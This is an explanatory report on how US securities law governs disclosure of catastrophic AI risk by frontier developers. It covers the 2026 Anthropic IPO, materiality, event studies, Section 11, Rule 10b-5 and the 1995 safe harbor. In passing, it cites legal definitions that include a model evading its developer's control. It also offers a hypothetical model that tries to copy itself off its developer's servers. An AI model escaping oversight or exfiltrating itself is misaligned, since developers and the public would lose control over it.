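# Disclosure of catastrophic AI risk: securities law and the valuation of AI companies

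## Background: AI companies, investors and warnings of catastrophe

Companies that sell shares to the US public must tell investors what could go wrong with the business. Some frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, think their own technology could contribute to mass death, so their warnings to investors cover an unusual subject. It is unclear how much such a warning must contain, how far it protects the company in court, and whether investors pay less for the shares after reading it.

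Until 2026 these questions were mostly hypothetical. In June of that year SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI, raised $75 billion in its initial public offering (IPO). In November Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised a record $81.3 billion in its own IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's offering document warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) judged that no company in modern history had gone to such extremes in a listing. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Investors still bought the shares, which began trading at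 a price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026).

This has several possible explanations, and the price alone isn't enough to determine which is right. Investors may not believe the warning, or they may have allowed for the danger long before Anthropic put it in a filing. They may reason that money will be of no use to them if a catastrophe happens. Or they may think lawyers included the whole passage out of caution.

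### What counts as a catastrophe

Catastrophic risk is the chance that an AI system contributes to mass death or very large damage. Existential risk is the subset that threatens humanity's survival. SB 53, a 2025 California law on frontier developers, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A California Assembly committee analysis gives the same figures. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

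Size is only half of the test. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The legislature excluded harm from information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model, harm from lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

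Misuse risk is the chance that people use an AI system to do serious harm. It only partly overlaps with catastrophic risk. Someone who builds a biological weapon with a model's help has misused the model, and the result could be a catastrophe. But a model that escapes its developer's control could cause a catastrophe without anyone misusing it, and plenty of misuse, such as phishing, stays far below the thresholds. The statutory wording also leaves a gap. If a criminal closely directs a model through a cyberattack that does $2 billion of damage, the attack has human oversight, so it seems to fall outside the clause on cyberattacks, even though an investor would want to know about it.

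The size of the harm to the public does not determine the size of the harm to shareholders. A billion dollars, the statutory threshold for property damage, is less than a tenth of one percent of Anthropic's value at listing. An incident of that size could still cost shareholders many times as much if customers left or governments restricted the product. Extinction would take everything from shareholders and everyone else. A prospectus covers the risks to shareholders. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about risks to the rest of the population, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus.

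### How the warnings reach investors

A private company can keep its accounts and concerns largely confidential, and its investors learn only what they negotiate to see. A company going public discloses information in stages. On June 1, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the sale of securities. A company files this statement, known as Form S-1, before first selling shares to the public. The announcement disclosed nothing about risk, and MLex's *Anthropic submits confidential S-1 to SEC in advance of IPO* (2026) noted the same day that the draft's risk disclosures remained confidential. Anthropic had still not filed publicly by September 6, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). A company that files confidentially must publish its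 filing at least 15 days before the roadshow, the round of meetings at which it markets the shares.

Some investors may get information before others. Gizmodo, citing a CNBC report based on unnamed sources, described meetings in San Francisco where Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, took questions from potential investors before the prospectus came out. Public hostility to AI was reportedly among the risks the prospectus would stress.

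Anthropic made its Form S-1 public on October 26. The main part of such a filing is the prospectus, where prospective buyers can read about the company's business, finances and risks. SEC staff review the filing, but the agency does not vouch for it. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) carries a notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

Once a company's shares trade publicly, it must file an annual report (Form 10-K) and a shorter report after each of the first three fiscal quarters (Form 10-Q). Its chief executive and finance chief must certify that these are accurate. Item 1A of the annual report covers the risk factors, which are the most significant risks to the company or its securities. According to the SEC's guide for investors, *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, companies generally list these in order of importance and in practice describe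 the risks but not how they are addressing them. A reader who wants to know how a developer handles a dangerous capability will therefore often learn more from its safety framework, which is its policy for testing and limiting such capabilities. SB 53 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish one. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

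Risk factor disclosure began in 1964, when the SEC suggested that sellers of "speculative" securities explain in a few short paragraphs what made them speculative. The SEC began requiring risk factors for all offerings in 1982 and for annual and quarterly reports in 2005, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. The current rule, Item 105 of Regulation S-K (reproduced by FindLaw), requires companies to explain concisely how each risk affects the company or the securities on offer. If the discussion exceeds 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages.

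Companies must explain how a risk affects them, so when they warn of AI's danger to the world, they must also describe the danger to their business. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic said its models might develop too fast for its safety measures, then went on to safety incidents, regulation and reputation, all of which "could adversely affect our business".

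Risk factors inform investors and protect the company against lawsuits. The securities lawyer Meredith Ervine (2026), in *AI: Should Risk Factors Warn of Terminator's 'Judgment Day'?*, named both purposes and noted that extinction fits neither well, because nobody would be left to invest or sue. Ervine nonetheless thought it would look strange for companies to say nothing about extinction when their chief executives discuss it in public.

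The defensive purpose of the warnings makes them harder to interpret. Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026) quotes Atkins calling risk factors "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers". Bloomberg Law's *SEC’s Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures* (2026) reports his view that companies catalogue "nearly every conceivable contingency" because they fear suits brought with hindsight. If he is right, a long and alarming list is weak evidence of what management expects, and investors have some reason to discount it.

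### From a warning to a share price

The usual starting point for valuing a company is the cash that it will produce for its owners. Aswath Damodaran (2024), who has written at length on valuing companies exposed to catastrophe, states the principle in one line: the value of a business is the present value of its expected cash flows. In symbols,

$$V=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\frac{E[C_t]}{(1+r)^t}$$

where *E[C_t]* is the cash that investors expect in year *t*, averaged over good and bad outcomes, and *r* is the cost of capital, the yearly return they demand for holding the company's securities. That return reflects what they could earn on an alternative investment of comparable risk, as Business Law Today's *Discounting in Valuation Litigation* (2026) explains. Take an invented company from which investors expect $10 billion a year forever, and suppose they demand 10%. The sum comes to $10 billion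 divided by 0.10, or $100 billion.

Damodaran argues that something can affect a company's value only if it changes the company's expected cash flows or their risk. A warning of catastrophe can do this in three ways.

Investors read the warning and expect less cash from the company, because they conclude that customers will leave, that regulators will step in, or that a disaster might end the business. If they now expect $9.5 billion a year, the company is worth $95 billion.

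If expected cash stays the same but investors require a 10.5% return for holding the shares instead of 10%, the value falls to about $95.2 billion. The required return can also fall if a candid account leaves investors less unsure about what they are buying.

*Expected legal costs* are also part of cash flow, but they are treated separately here because a warning can reduce them even if nobody changes their mind about the technology. Shareholders who knew of a danger will find it harder to claim later that the company deceived them. If the warning cuts the present value of expected legal costs from $3 billion to $1 billion, it adds $2 billion to the value of the company. But the warning could also increase these costs by giving victims of an accident written evidence that the company foresaw it.

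An analyst can easily count a catastrophe twice in this calculation. Suppose the company is worth $100 billion if no disaster comes, and investors see a 5% chance of one that leaves shareholders with nothing. The expected value is then $95 billion. An analyst who also raises the discount rate to 10.5%, because the prospect is frightening, arrives at about $90.5 billion and has counted the same danger twice. Damodaran (2016) warns against putting such fears into the discount rate, which is meant to measure the risks of a business that keeps going. In the standard approach, the required return should rise only for risks that investors cannot escape by spreading their money over many companies. It is harder to say whether an AI catastrophe is such a risk, because a large enough one would hit every company at once.

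### How researchers measure the effect

The standard tool is the event study, for which MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, is the usual reference. The idea is to compare what a share did when some news came out with what it would have done without the news. Nobody can observe the latter, so researchers estimate it. They take a stretch of ordinary trading before the event, perhaps 120 days, and work out how strongly the share tends to move with the market. This sensitivity is its beta. They then use beta and the market's actual movement on the day to predict the share's return, and subtract the prediction from what happened. The remainder is the abnormal return:

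$$AR = R_{share}-(\alpha+\beta R_{market})$$

Here *α* is the share's average return when the market doesn't move, which is close to zero over a single day. Suppose a share rises 3% on a day when the market rises 1%. If the share has average sensitivity to the market, a beta of 1, its predicted return is 1% and its abnormal return is 2%. If it usually moves twice as much as the market, a beta of 2, its predicted return is 2% and only the remaining 1% can be attributed to the news.

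Even then, the 2% may be noise. If the share's return differs from its predicted return by about 3 percentage points on a typical day, an abnormal return of 2% is not unusual. Researchers reduce the noise by averaging over many companies. With 100 companies whose news came on different, unrelated days, the noise in the average falls to about 0.3 points, and an average abnormal return of 2% is easy to distinguish from it. When one piece of news reaches all 100 on the same day, their errors are correlated, and averaging reduces the noise much less.

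The choice of date matters as much as the arithmetic. It should be the day the market first learned the news, and the window around it should be as short as possible, as Ekkayokkaya (2023) advises in *Event study methods in corporate governance studies*. Longer windows include reactions to other news, and small prediction errors add up. *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* (2025) shows that abnormal returns are in general "inconsistent" estimators of causal effects, meaning that they may not approach the true effect however much data a researcher collects. The problem is worst in studies that follow returns over months or years. A one-day reaction to a clearly dated surprise is therefore much better evidence than a year of poor returns after a gloomy filing.

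The method is poorly suited to Anthropic's own warnings. The shares were not yet trading when the warnings became public on October 26, so there was no price to react. Observers relied instead on prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes such as the company's value at listing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) used them to infer a drop of about 4%, but that was in response to the company's third-quarter revenue, not its warnings. The first trading day came more than three weeks later, and the shares closed 17% above the offer price while US indexes hit seven-month lows, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). The gain looks even stronger against a weak market, but it partly measures how low the company and its banks set the offer price. A share on its first day also has no trading history from which to estimate a beta.

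### The risk and the disclosure of the risk

An event study of a warning measures only the market's reaction to what was new in it. Nolan was not surprised by Anthropic's passages on catastrophe because the company had said such things so often before, and Amodei's estimate was already public. If the shares had been trading in October and had not moved, investors could have thought the danger negligible, but they could equally have lowered their valuation of the company years earlier because of it.

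Whether a risk lowers a company's value and whether disclosing it does so are separate questions, and evidence on one is easily mistaken for evidence on the other. A danger can depress a share price for years, yet describing it in a filing may have no effect because investors already knew about it. Disclosure can also move the price when the danger itself has not changed. If the price falls, the business is no worse than it was that morning, but earlier buyers had been paying too much, and a candid filing a year before would have spared some of them the loss. If the price rises, investors may have feared something worse, or may value the legal protection that disclosure provides.

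To tell the two effects apart, researchers need cases where one changes and the other does not. The SEC's 2005 rule is useful because it made companies start including risk factors in their annual reports, whether or not their businesses had become more dangerous. Industrial accidents provide the reverse case, since an explosion reveals a hazard to investors whatever the company had written about it.

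## What US securities law requires AI developers to disclose

US securities law lets a company stay silent unless a rule requires disclosure, so an AI developer's duty to warn investors about catastrophic risk depends on the wording of particular rules. As of December 2026, the SEC does not appear to have adopted any rule specific to AI catastrophe. *Our Proxy Disclosure & Executive Compensation Conferences* (Ervine, 2026) reports that SEC enforcement staff named AI-related fraud as a priority at conferences in October 2026, but this does not change what companies must disclose. Developers therefore follow the general rules that the SEC wrote for all companies.

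### Risk factors, trends and missing facts

Most of these rules are in Regulation S-K, the SEC's catalogue of the non-financial information that filings must contain. Item 105, the rule on risk factors, requires companies to discuss the material factors that make an investment speculative or risky. It discourages warnings that could apply to any company. Since 2020, a company that includes such warnings must put them at the end of the risk factor section, under the heading "General Risk Factors". Item 105 does not require the company to estimate how likely a risk is, so even if a developer's chief executive has publicly estimated the chance that AI destroys humanity, the developer can leave the number out of its filing and describe the danger in words.

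Item 303 requires management, when discussing the company's results in a filing, to describe known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on revenue, income or access to cash. "Reasonably likely" is a lower threshold than "more likely than not", but an accident with a 1% chance of happening in a given year would probably still not meet it. Item 303 is better suited to the slower, more predictable effects of dangerous capabilities, such as safety testing that keeps delaying products or a government that has started to restrict sales of the strongest models.

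SEC guidance from 1989 could slightly widen the duty to disclose known uncertainties. Management need not disclose an uncertain event if it determines that the event is not reasonably likely to happen. If it cannot determine that, it must assume the event will happen and disclose the uncertainty, unless a material effect is still not reasonably likely. A developer that had no idea how likely its model was to cause a disaster would have to make this assumption, though management could usually avoid doing so by judging the chance to be small.

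Companies must also disclose any other material facts needed to keep the required statements from misleading investors. Rule 408 imposes this duty for registration statements and Rule 12b-20 for annual and quarterly reports. For example, a prospectus might say that a company tests every model for its ability to help build biological weapons. If the newest model failed the test and the company released it anyway, that statement would mislead investors even if true, and the company must disclose the failed test and the release.

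### When a remote danger is material

All of these duties cover only material information. The Supreme Court defined the term in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a dispute over what shareholders needed to know before voting on whether to sell their company's assets. A lower court had counted a fact as material if a shareholder *might* consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this would lead companies to bury shareholders in trivia, so it required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important or, in other words, that the fact would significantly alter the "total mix" of available information.

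In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court applied this test to the buying and selling of shares. Basic, a manufacturer, had publicly and falsely denied three times that it was in merger talks, and shareholders who sold before the merger sued. The Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on a balance between its probability and its magnitude, in light of everything else the company does. It declined to set a point at which merger talks automatically become material.

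Take an invented developer worth $1 trillion that has a 1% chance each year of an accident costing it $100 billion. Its expected loss is

$$0.01 \times 100 \text{ billion dollars} = 1 \text{ billion dollars a year}$$

which is 0.1% of the company's value. That looks too small to matter. Share prices routinely move by more than 0.1% within an hour, and accountants often start from a rule of thumb that misstatements below 5% are immaterial (although SEC staff warned in 1999 against relying on the rule alone).

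But 0.1% is the expected loss from only one year of a risk that recurs every year. At a 10% discount rate, an expected loss of $1 billion a year forever has a present value of $10 billion, or 1% of the company. The average also leaves out how much losses vary. Shareholders would lose nothing in most years but a tenth of their investment in a year with an accident, and the chance of at least one such accident in ten years is nearly 10%. A reasonable investor could be unconcerned by a certain loss of $1 billion and still want to know about a small chance of losing $100 billion, especially if the shares make up much of their savings. *Basic* leaves room for this, because the Court described balancing probability against magnitude, not multiplying them and applying a cut-off.

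By the same arithmetic, new evidence about a danger can be more material than the danger itself. If an internal test raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 5%, the present value of the expected losses rises from $10 billion to $50 billion, and the company is worth 4% less than investors thought. A bad test result known only inside the company could therefore change the total mix of information a lot. Another general warning that AI might cause a catastrophe would hardly change it, because people who follow AI have already heard that.

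A lawyer could argue either way on whether the risk of extinction is material. No loss could be larger, and if the developer also saw a 1% yearly chance of extinction, the expected loss to shareholders would be $10 billion a year. But extinction would destroy the value of every other investment too, so knowing about the risk does little to help an investor choose between one company's shares and another's. Smaller catastrophes are more easily shown to be material because they leave customers, courts and competitors in place.

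### Who can sue over silence

Investors can enforce the disclosure rules for a registration statement by suing under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. It covers untrue statements, misleading omissions, and any failure to state a material fact that the rules required. If Item 105 called for a warning about loss of control and the prospectus had none, buyers could sue. They need not prove that anyone intended to deceive them. The company has few defenses, but directors and the banks that sold the shares can avoid liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care.

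Section 11 has limits. Courts judge the registration statement as it stood on the day it took effect, so a company is not liable under Section 11 for omitting a danger it discovers a month later. Buyers must show that their shares were registered under that statement, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023), and this becomes difficult once employees and early investors sell unregistered shares into the same market. Damages also cannot exceed the price at which the company offered the shares. For Anthropic, this caps damages at roughly what it raised in its IPO, or about 5% of its value when trading began.

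For other statements, investors mostly rely on Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general rule against securities fraud. It covers annual reports, interviews and conference presentations, but plaintiffs must prove much more. *Disasters and Disclosures* (Langevoort 2019) groups the requirements into three: the company said something materially false or misleading, it did so deliberately or recklessly, and the deception caused the loss. To prove the third, plaintiffs must show both that investors relied on the deception when they bought and that the price fell when the truth came out.

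In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court decided whether silence alone could meet the first of these requirements. Macquarie owned terminals that stored high-sulfur fuel oil and other liquids. A United Nations agency had adopted a limit on sulfur in shipping fuel, effective in 2020, that threatened demand for the oil. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its filings. In 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for the oil had declined, and its shares fell about 41%. Moab, an investor, argued that Item 303 had required Macquarie to disclose the threat and that its silence was therefore fraud.

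The Court unanimously disagreed. Rule 10b-5(b), the clause on misleading statements, prohibits half-truths but not pure omissions. A half-truth is a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out, whereas a pure omission makes no statement misleading. The Court did not decide whether a pure omission could violate the rule's other clauses, which cover fraudulent schemes and practices. The SEC can still act against a company that leaves required information out of its reports.

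The consequences of a developer's silence about loss of control can thus depend on the document. If the silence is in an IPO prospectus, buyers can sue the company. In an annual report, it may also violate Item 105, but investors cannot sue under Rule 10b-5(b) unless they identify a statement that the silence made misleading.

### Private, newly listed and long-listed developers

A private developer has almost none of these duties. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, a Social Science Research Council policy brief by Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), explains that the SEC's anti-fraud rules apply to private developers but its reporting requirements do not. A developer commits fraud if it tells a venture fund that its safeguards work when it knows they don't, but if it doesn't mention them, the fund has to ask.

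Strauss and colleagues blame the JOBS Act of 2012 for letting such companies stay private for so long. Before the act, a company had to begin public reporting when it reached 500 shareholders of record. Congress raised the threshold to 2,000, or 500 who are not accredited investors, a category that includes people with high incomes or substantial wealth. Employees who receive shares as pay do not count, and a vehicle that pools money from many investors counts as one shareholder. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together raised more than $50 billion in venture capital under these rules.

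Newly listed developers face the strictest combination of duties. SpaceX and Anthropic had to comply with Regulation S-K in their registration statements, can be sued under Section 11 for material misstatements or omissions in those statements, and must now file regular reports. Buyers have at most three years after an offering to sue under Section 11, so both companies remain exposed until some time in 2029.

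A listed company must promptly report only certain material events, by filing a Form 8-K within four business days. These events include material cybersecurity incidents, but there is no item for AI accidents. The cybersecurity item would probably apply if hackers stole a model, but it fits less well if a model misbehaved inside its developer's own systems. If no item applies, investors may have to wait for the next quarterly report, which must describe material changes in the company's risk factors. That wait may soon become longer. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to let companies report every six months instead of every three, and by September observers widely expected it to adopt the change despite considerable opposition, according to Cahill's *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting* (2026).

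Long-listed companies with AI businesses, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, have the same reporting duties, but most investors who buy their shares on the market can sue only under Rule 10b-5. Section 11 applies to such a company's latest annual report when the company sells new shares or bonds under Form S-3, a short registration statement that incorporates that report. In May, the SEC proposed letting more companies use Form S-3, which would make more annual-report warnings subject to Section 11.

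Whether a risk is material also depends on the company's size. A $100 billion accident would cost a $1 trillion developer a tenth of its value but a $4 trillion company only a fortieth. If two companies faced the same risk from similar models, the one with a large advertising or software business would have a better argument that the risk was immaterial.

### Putting a risk "in play"

Langevoort, a law professor at Georgetown, thinks companies should ideally have a duty to disclose every serious risk, because society gains nothing when they deliberately conceal danger. But he finds no clear duty of this kind in the law. SEC requirements bring out some risks "neither consistently nor adequately", in his words, and courts in fraud cases have only partly filled the gap. Under the case law, a company need not reveal a risk until it has said enough to put that kind of risk "in play".

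His main example is the 2015 collapse of the Fundão dam in Brazil, which released a flood of toxic mining waste. The dam belonged to a joint venture between the mining companies Vale and BHP Billiton, and investors sued both in New York. They alleged that each company had known the dam was at risk while advertising its commitment to safety. Vale had said it sought "nothing less than zero harm", and BHP had said that the health and safety of its people must come first. The judge in the Vale case held that such statements were puffery, too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. A few months later, another judge in the same court held that BHP's statements could mislead, because the company had stressed safety "over and over and over" and evidently knew that investors cared about it.

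Frontier developers repeatedly discuss misuse in public. They publish tests of how their models could help a criminal and describe the safeguards meant to prevent it. California's SB 53 requires the larger developers to publish safety frameworks, so they cannot stop discussing the subject. These documents are not addressed to investors, but Rule 10b-5 can apply to any public statement that investors would take into account. If a developer promises safeguards against help with biological weapons in its framework and knows that those safeguards fail, it has told a half-truth or made a false statement.

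Loss of control is a harder case. A developer might describe its defenses against criminals but never mention that its own systems could escape its control. Because Langevoort's rule concerns the *particular kind* of risk, the company could argue that discussing misuse did not oblige it to disclose the risk of losing control. Investors would reply that it had promised "safe" AI, which covers both. The dam cases suggest that the outcome would depend on how specific the promise was, how often the company repeated it, and which judge heard the case. A developer like Anthropic, which built its reputation on safety, would find it hard to dismiss its own statements as puffery. One that rarely mentions safety would have an easier defense, so the doctrine gives developers a reason to say less about it.

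Langevoort describes a real gap, but it is narrower for AI companies than the phrase "no clear-cut duty" suggests. Item 105 applies whether or not a company has raised the subject, and Section 11 lets buyers in an IPO enforce it. *Macquarie*, decided five years after his article, confirmed his account for annual reports, where whether private investors have a case often depends on whether the company has raised the subject.

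### Harm that shareholders never bear

Suppose someone uses a developer's model to design a pathogen that kills thousands of people, but investigators never learn that a model was involved, so the developer's shareholders lose nothing. If the developer knew beforehand that this could happen, was the risk material?

SEC chairman Atkins (2026) argued in *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy* that information is material only if it helps investors evaluate financial returns, because returns are the interest that reasonable investors share. He rejected "double materiality", the idea that companies should also disclose their effects on the world. His argument is not conclusive, because the definition in *TSC* does not mention returns, and he supported the step from "important to a reasonable investor" to "important for returns" by citing speeches by two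 SEC commissioners. One of them, Hester Peirce, acknowledged that investors may also be thinking about other things. For risk factors, though, his view is the stronger one, because Item 105 covers what makes the *investment* risky.

Even when a disaster hurts shareholders, they can lose no more than they invested. If a $1 trillion developer causes $5 trillion of damage and goes bankrupt paying for it, its shareholders lose $1 trillion, and victims, insurers and governments bear the other $4 trillion. At a yearly probability of 1%, the expected loss is $50 billion a year, of which shareholders bear $10 billion. A prospectus that perfectly described the risk to the investment would still cover only a fifth of the expected harm.

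Some investors would bear more of this harm. A pension fund that owns shares across the whole stock market would lose money on its other holdings if one company damaged the rest, so it has a purely financial reason to care about that damage. Atkins's wording, which refers to the returns of "the investment", leaves this interest out. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation also complicates the question, because directors of such companies must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. A reasonable shareholder in such a company might consider harm to the public important when voting, but no securities rule clearly requires disclosure on that basis.

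### The 2026 review of Regulation S-K

Atkins also wants to change what companies write under Item 105. In January 2026 he opened a general review of Regulation S-K with *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), which invited comments until April 13. In a speech that February, he recalled that when he voted as a commissioner in 2005 to put risk factors in annual reports, he and his colleagues expected two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night" (*SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*). S&P 500 companies averaged nearly 14 pages in 2024, according to a Deloitte and University of Southern California report cited in Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* (2026).

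Atkins said the remedy depends on what risk factors are for. If management writes them to inform investors, he said, the SEC or the company could publish a separate list of risks common to most businesses, such as legislation and regulation, geopolitics and natural disasters. The list would work like the general terms and conditions of any investment, and a company would refer to it and describe only the risks particular to itself. If risk factors are mainly a defense against lawsuits, the SEC could instead create a safe harbor in addition to the existing one for forward-looking statements. A company would then not be liable, under some or all of the anti-fraud rules, for failing to disclose the effects of "publicized events" likely to affect most companies.

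The US Chamber of Commerce supported the safe harbor because it would reduce lawsuits after wars and other large shocks. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, objected that when many companies share a risk, investors most need to know how exposed each one is and what it plans to do. The Californian pension fund CalPERS agreed with companies that boilerplate helps nobody, but opposed replacing company-specific warnings with a general list. The law firm Jones Day went further than Atkins, proposing that courts treat a company's choice of which risks to disclose as an opinion. Investors could then win only by proving that management did not believe that opinion or had left out facts.

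Lawyers who represent investors were the most critical. In *SEC Risk-Disclosure Rule Changes Seem Certain & Are Certainly Troubling*, Ormsbee, Jensen and Goudreault (2026) complained that Atkins had not defined a publicized event or "most companies". They also argued that asking what keeps management awake replaces the investor's view of materiality with the company's. Atkins partly answered this in July, when he quoted the reasonable-investor test from *TSC* and called it an objective standard. Their stronger, practical argument is that companies may keep writing detailed warnings whatever list the SEC publishes, because they use those warnings as a defense in court. Foley & Lardner, whose clients include companies that would benefit, acknowledged that a narrower scope for lawsuits could leave investors less prepared for foreseeable disruptions.

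By December the SEC did not appear to have proposed a rule based on these ideas. Its regulatory agenda had scheduled a proposal on the "rationalization of disclosure practices" for October, according to Fenwick's *SEC Publishes Spring 2026 Reg Flex Agenda* (2026). On November 13 the SEC (2026) proposed simplifying the disclosure of executives' pay, which falls under a different item of Regulation S-K. In July, Atkins had spoken favorably of a "materiality overlay" that would let companies omit immaterial information even where a specific item calls for it. This would change little for catastrophe warnings, since Item 105 already covers only material risks.

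An AI catastrophe should probably count as a general risk for a supermarket. A pandemic that someone engineered with an AI model would affect the supermarket much as a natural pandemic would, and its managers know nothing about the danger that investors don't. The same event should count as a specific risk for the model's developer, which could cause the disaster, face the lawsuits and lose the right to sell its product. The developer also has test results that no outsider has seen.

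Ormsbee and colleagues asked when a company must disclose that a common risk threatens it in an uncommon way, and Atkins's sketch does not answer them. A catastrophe that has never happened is probably not a "publicized event", so the safe harbor might not protect a company that does not disclose the risk of one. But if one developer's model caused a disaster that disrupted the whole economy, a rival whose model had the same flaw could argue that the disaster was a publicized event affecting most companies. It could then claim that it need not disclose what the event meant for its own business. Investors would want that information most, which is the argument Norges Bank made for company-specific disclosure.

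### Proposals for AI-specific disclosure

Strauss and colleagues, by contrast, want to add disclosure requirements for AI. They base their proposal on the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule, which requires companies to report material incidents on Form 8-K and to describe each year how they manage the risk. The SEC would first issue guidance on how existing rules apply to AI, then create an 8-K item for AI incidents and a permanent section of the annual report covering who oversees the AI systems, how the company tests and monitors them, and which outside suppliers it depends on. Because none of this would bind private developers, they would also reverse parts of the JOBS Act, for instance by counting each investor in a pooled vehicle individually.

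Their evidence that companies disclose too little comes from 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. A small language model classified the tone of those with enough text, labeling 4,952 positive, 1,367 negative and 1,121 neutral. Most of the filings announced deals or financial results, and few mentioned safety. This shows that companies use the form to publicize good news about AI. It is weaker evidence of concealment, because the number of material incidents that went unreported can't be determined from the sample. Large technology companies also made few of the filings, with 14 from Amazon and 10 from Microsoft.

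The proposal would probably improve disclosure of ordinary failures. Its examples include a model that misprices loans, an outage that interrupts service, and the sudden loss of a supplier's model. Strauss and colleagues deliberately tie the duty to report to effects on a company's operations, customers, compliance or finances, rather than to what a model can do. This is a serious limitation for catastrophic risk. If a model tried to copy itself out of its developer's servers and engineers stopped it in time, the business might be unaffected, and the developer would then have nothing to report on Form 8-K. Yet such a near miss could change an investor's estimate of the danger more than any outage would. The company might mention it in the annual section when describing how it responds to problems, but that could be many months later.

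## When a risk warning protects a company and when it misleads

A good risk warning can defeat a shareholder lawsuit under either a safe harbor that Congress created in 1995 or "bespeaks caution", an older doctrine made by judges. According to Foley & Lardner, Atkins blames both for the length of risk factor sections. Corporate Compliance Insights noted that most companies kept their long lists even after the SEC tried to reduce disclosure in 2020.

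Under both defenses, the warning protects another statement, usually a hopeful one about the future. A developer that forecasts rapid growth and also warns that an accident could halt its sales will be in a better legal position if that happens. The warning does not protect a false claim about the present, and it can itself mislead investors if such an accident has already happened.

### The 1995 safe harbor

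Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act after companies complained that shareholders sued them whenever a forecast failed and the share price dropped. The Act's safe harbor, set out in the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, applies only to private lawsuits, so the SEC can still act against a company that meets the safe harbor's conditions.

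1. The company must already have been filing public reports when it made the statement, and no exclusion can apply. The exclusions cover IPOs, takeover bids and formal financial statements, as well as companies that were recently under an order for breaking the anti-fraud rules.
2. The statement must be forward-looking. Congress included forecasts of revenue and other financial figures, management's plans for products and operations, predictions of economic performance, and the assumptions behind any of these.
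3. The company wins if it identified the statement as forward-looking and added "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could make the results differ. It also wins if the statement was immaterial.
4. Even without a good warning, the company wins unless investors prove that an executive officer made or approved the statement with actual knowledge that it was false or misleading. Recklessness, which is enough for other claims under Rule 10b-5, is not enough here.

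The second step excludes much of what a developer would say about safety. The safe harbor can cover a plan, such as "We plan to strengthen our safeguards before releasing our next model", but no warning protects a claim about the present, such as "Our current model cannot help a beginner make a biological weapon". Some sentences mix the two, such as "we expect to avoid serious incidents because our monitoring catches every escape attempt". The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held in *In re Quality Systems* (2017) that the safe harbor can protect only the prediction in such a sentence.

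Courts have argued most about what makes a caution "meaningful". According to the congressional report on the 1995 act, boilerplate would not count, but a company need not name the particular factor that later makes its forecast fail. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, took a stricter line in *Asher v. Baxter* (2004). Baxter, a maker of medical products, had warned of several specific risks before it missed its growth forecasts. The court refused to dismiss the case because internal documents might show that Baxter had left out a risk it considered more important. The law firm Paul, Weiss wrote in 2007 that, under this decision, a company could avoid a search of its files only if its warning had identified the risk that came true. Some lawyers feared that companies would stop making forecasts, but the firm found that this had not happened.

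*Asher* gives a developer a reason to name even remote catastrophes. A company that forecasts growth and warns only about competition and chip shortages would be exposed to investor lawsuits if a model caused a disaster and governments halted sales. Investors could ask for its test results to find out whether the company had been worried about such a disaster. Adding a paragraph to the risk factors takes little work compared with defending such a lawsuit.

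The third and fourth steps are alternatives. On a literal reading, a chief executive can make a forecast they know is false and still escape liability if the warnings are good enough. The Ninth Circuit adopted this reading in *In re Cutera* (2010). The D.C. Circuit narrowed it in 2015, in a case against the electronics company Harman, by holding that a warning is not meaningful if it says something might happen when the company knows it already has.

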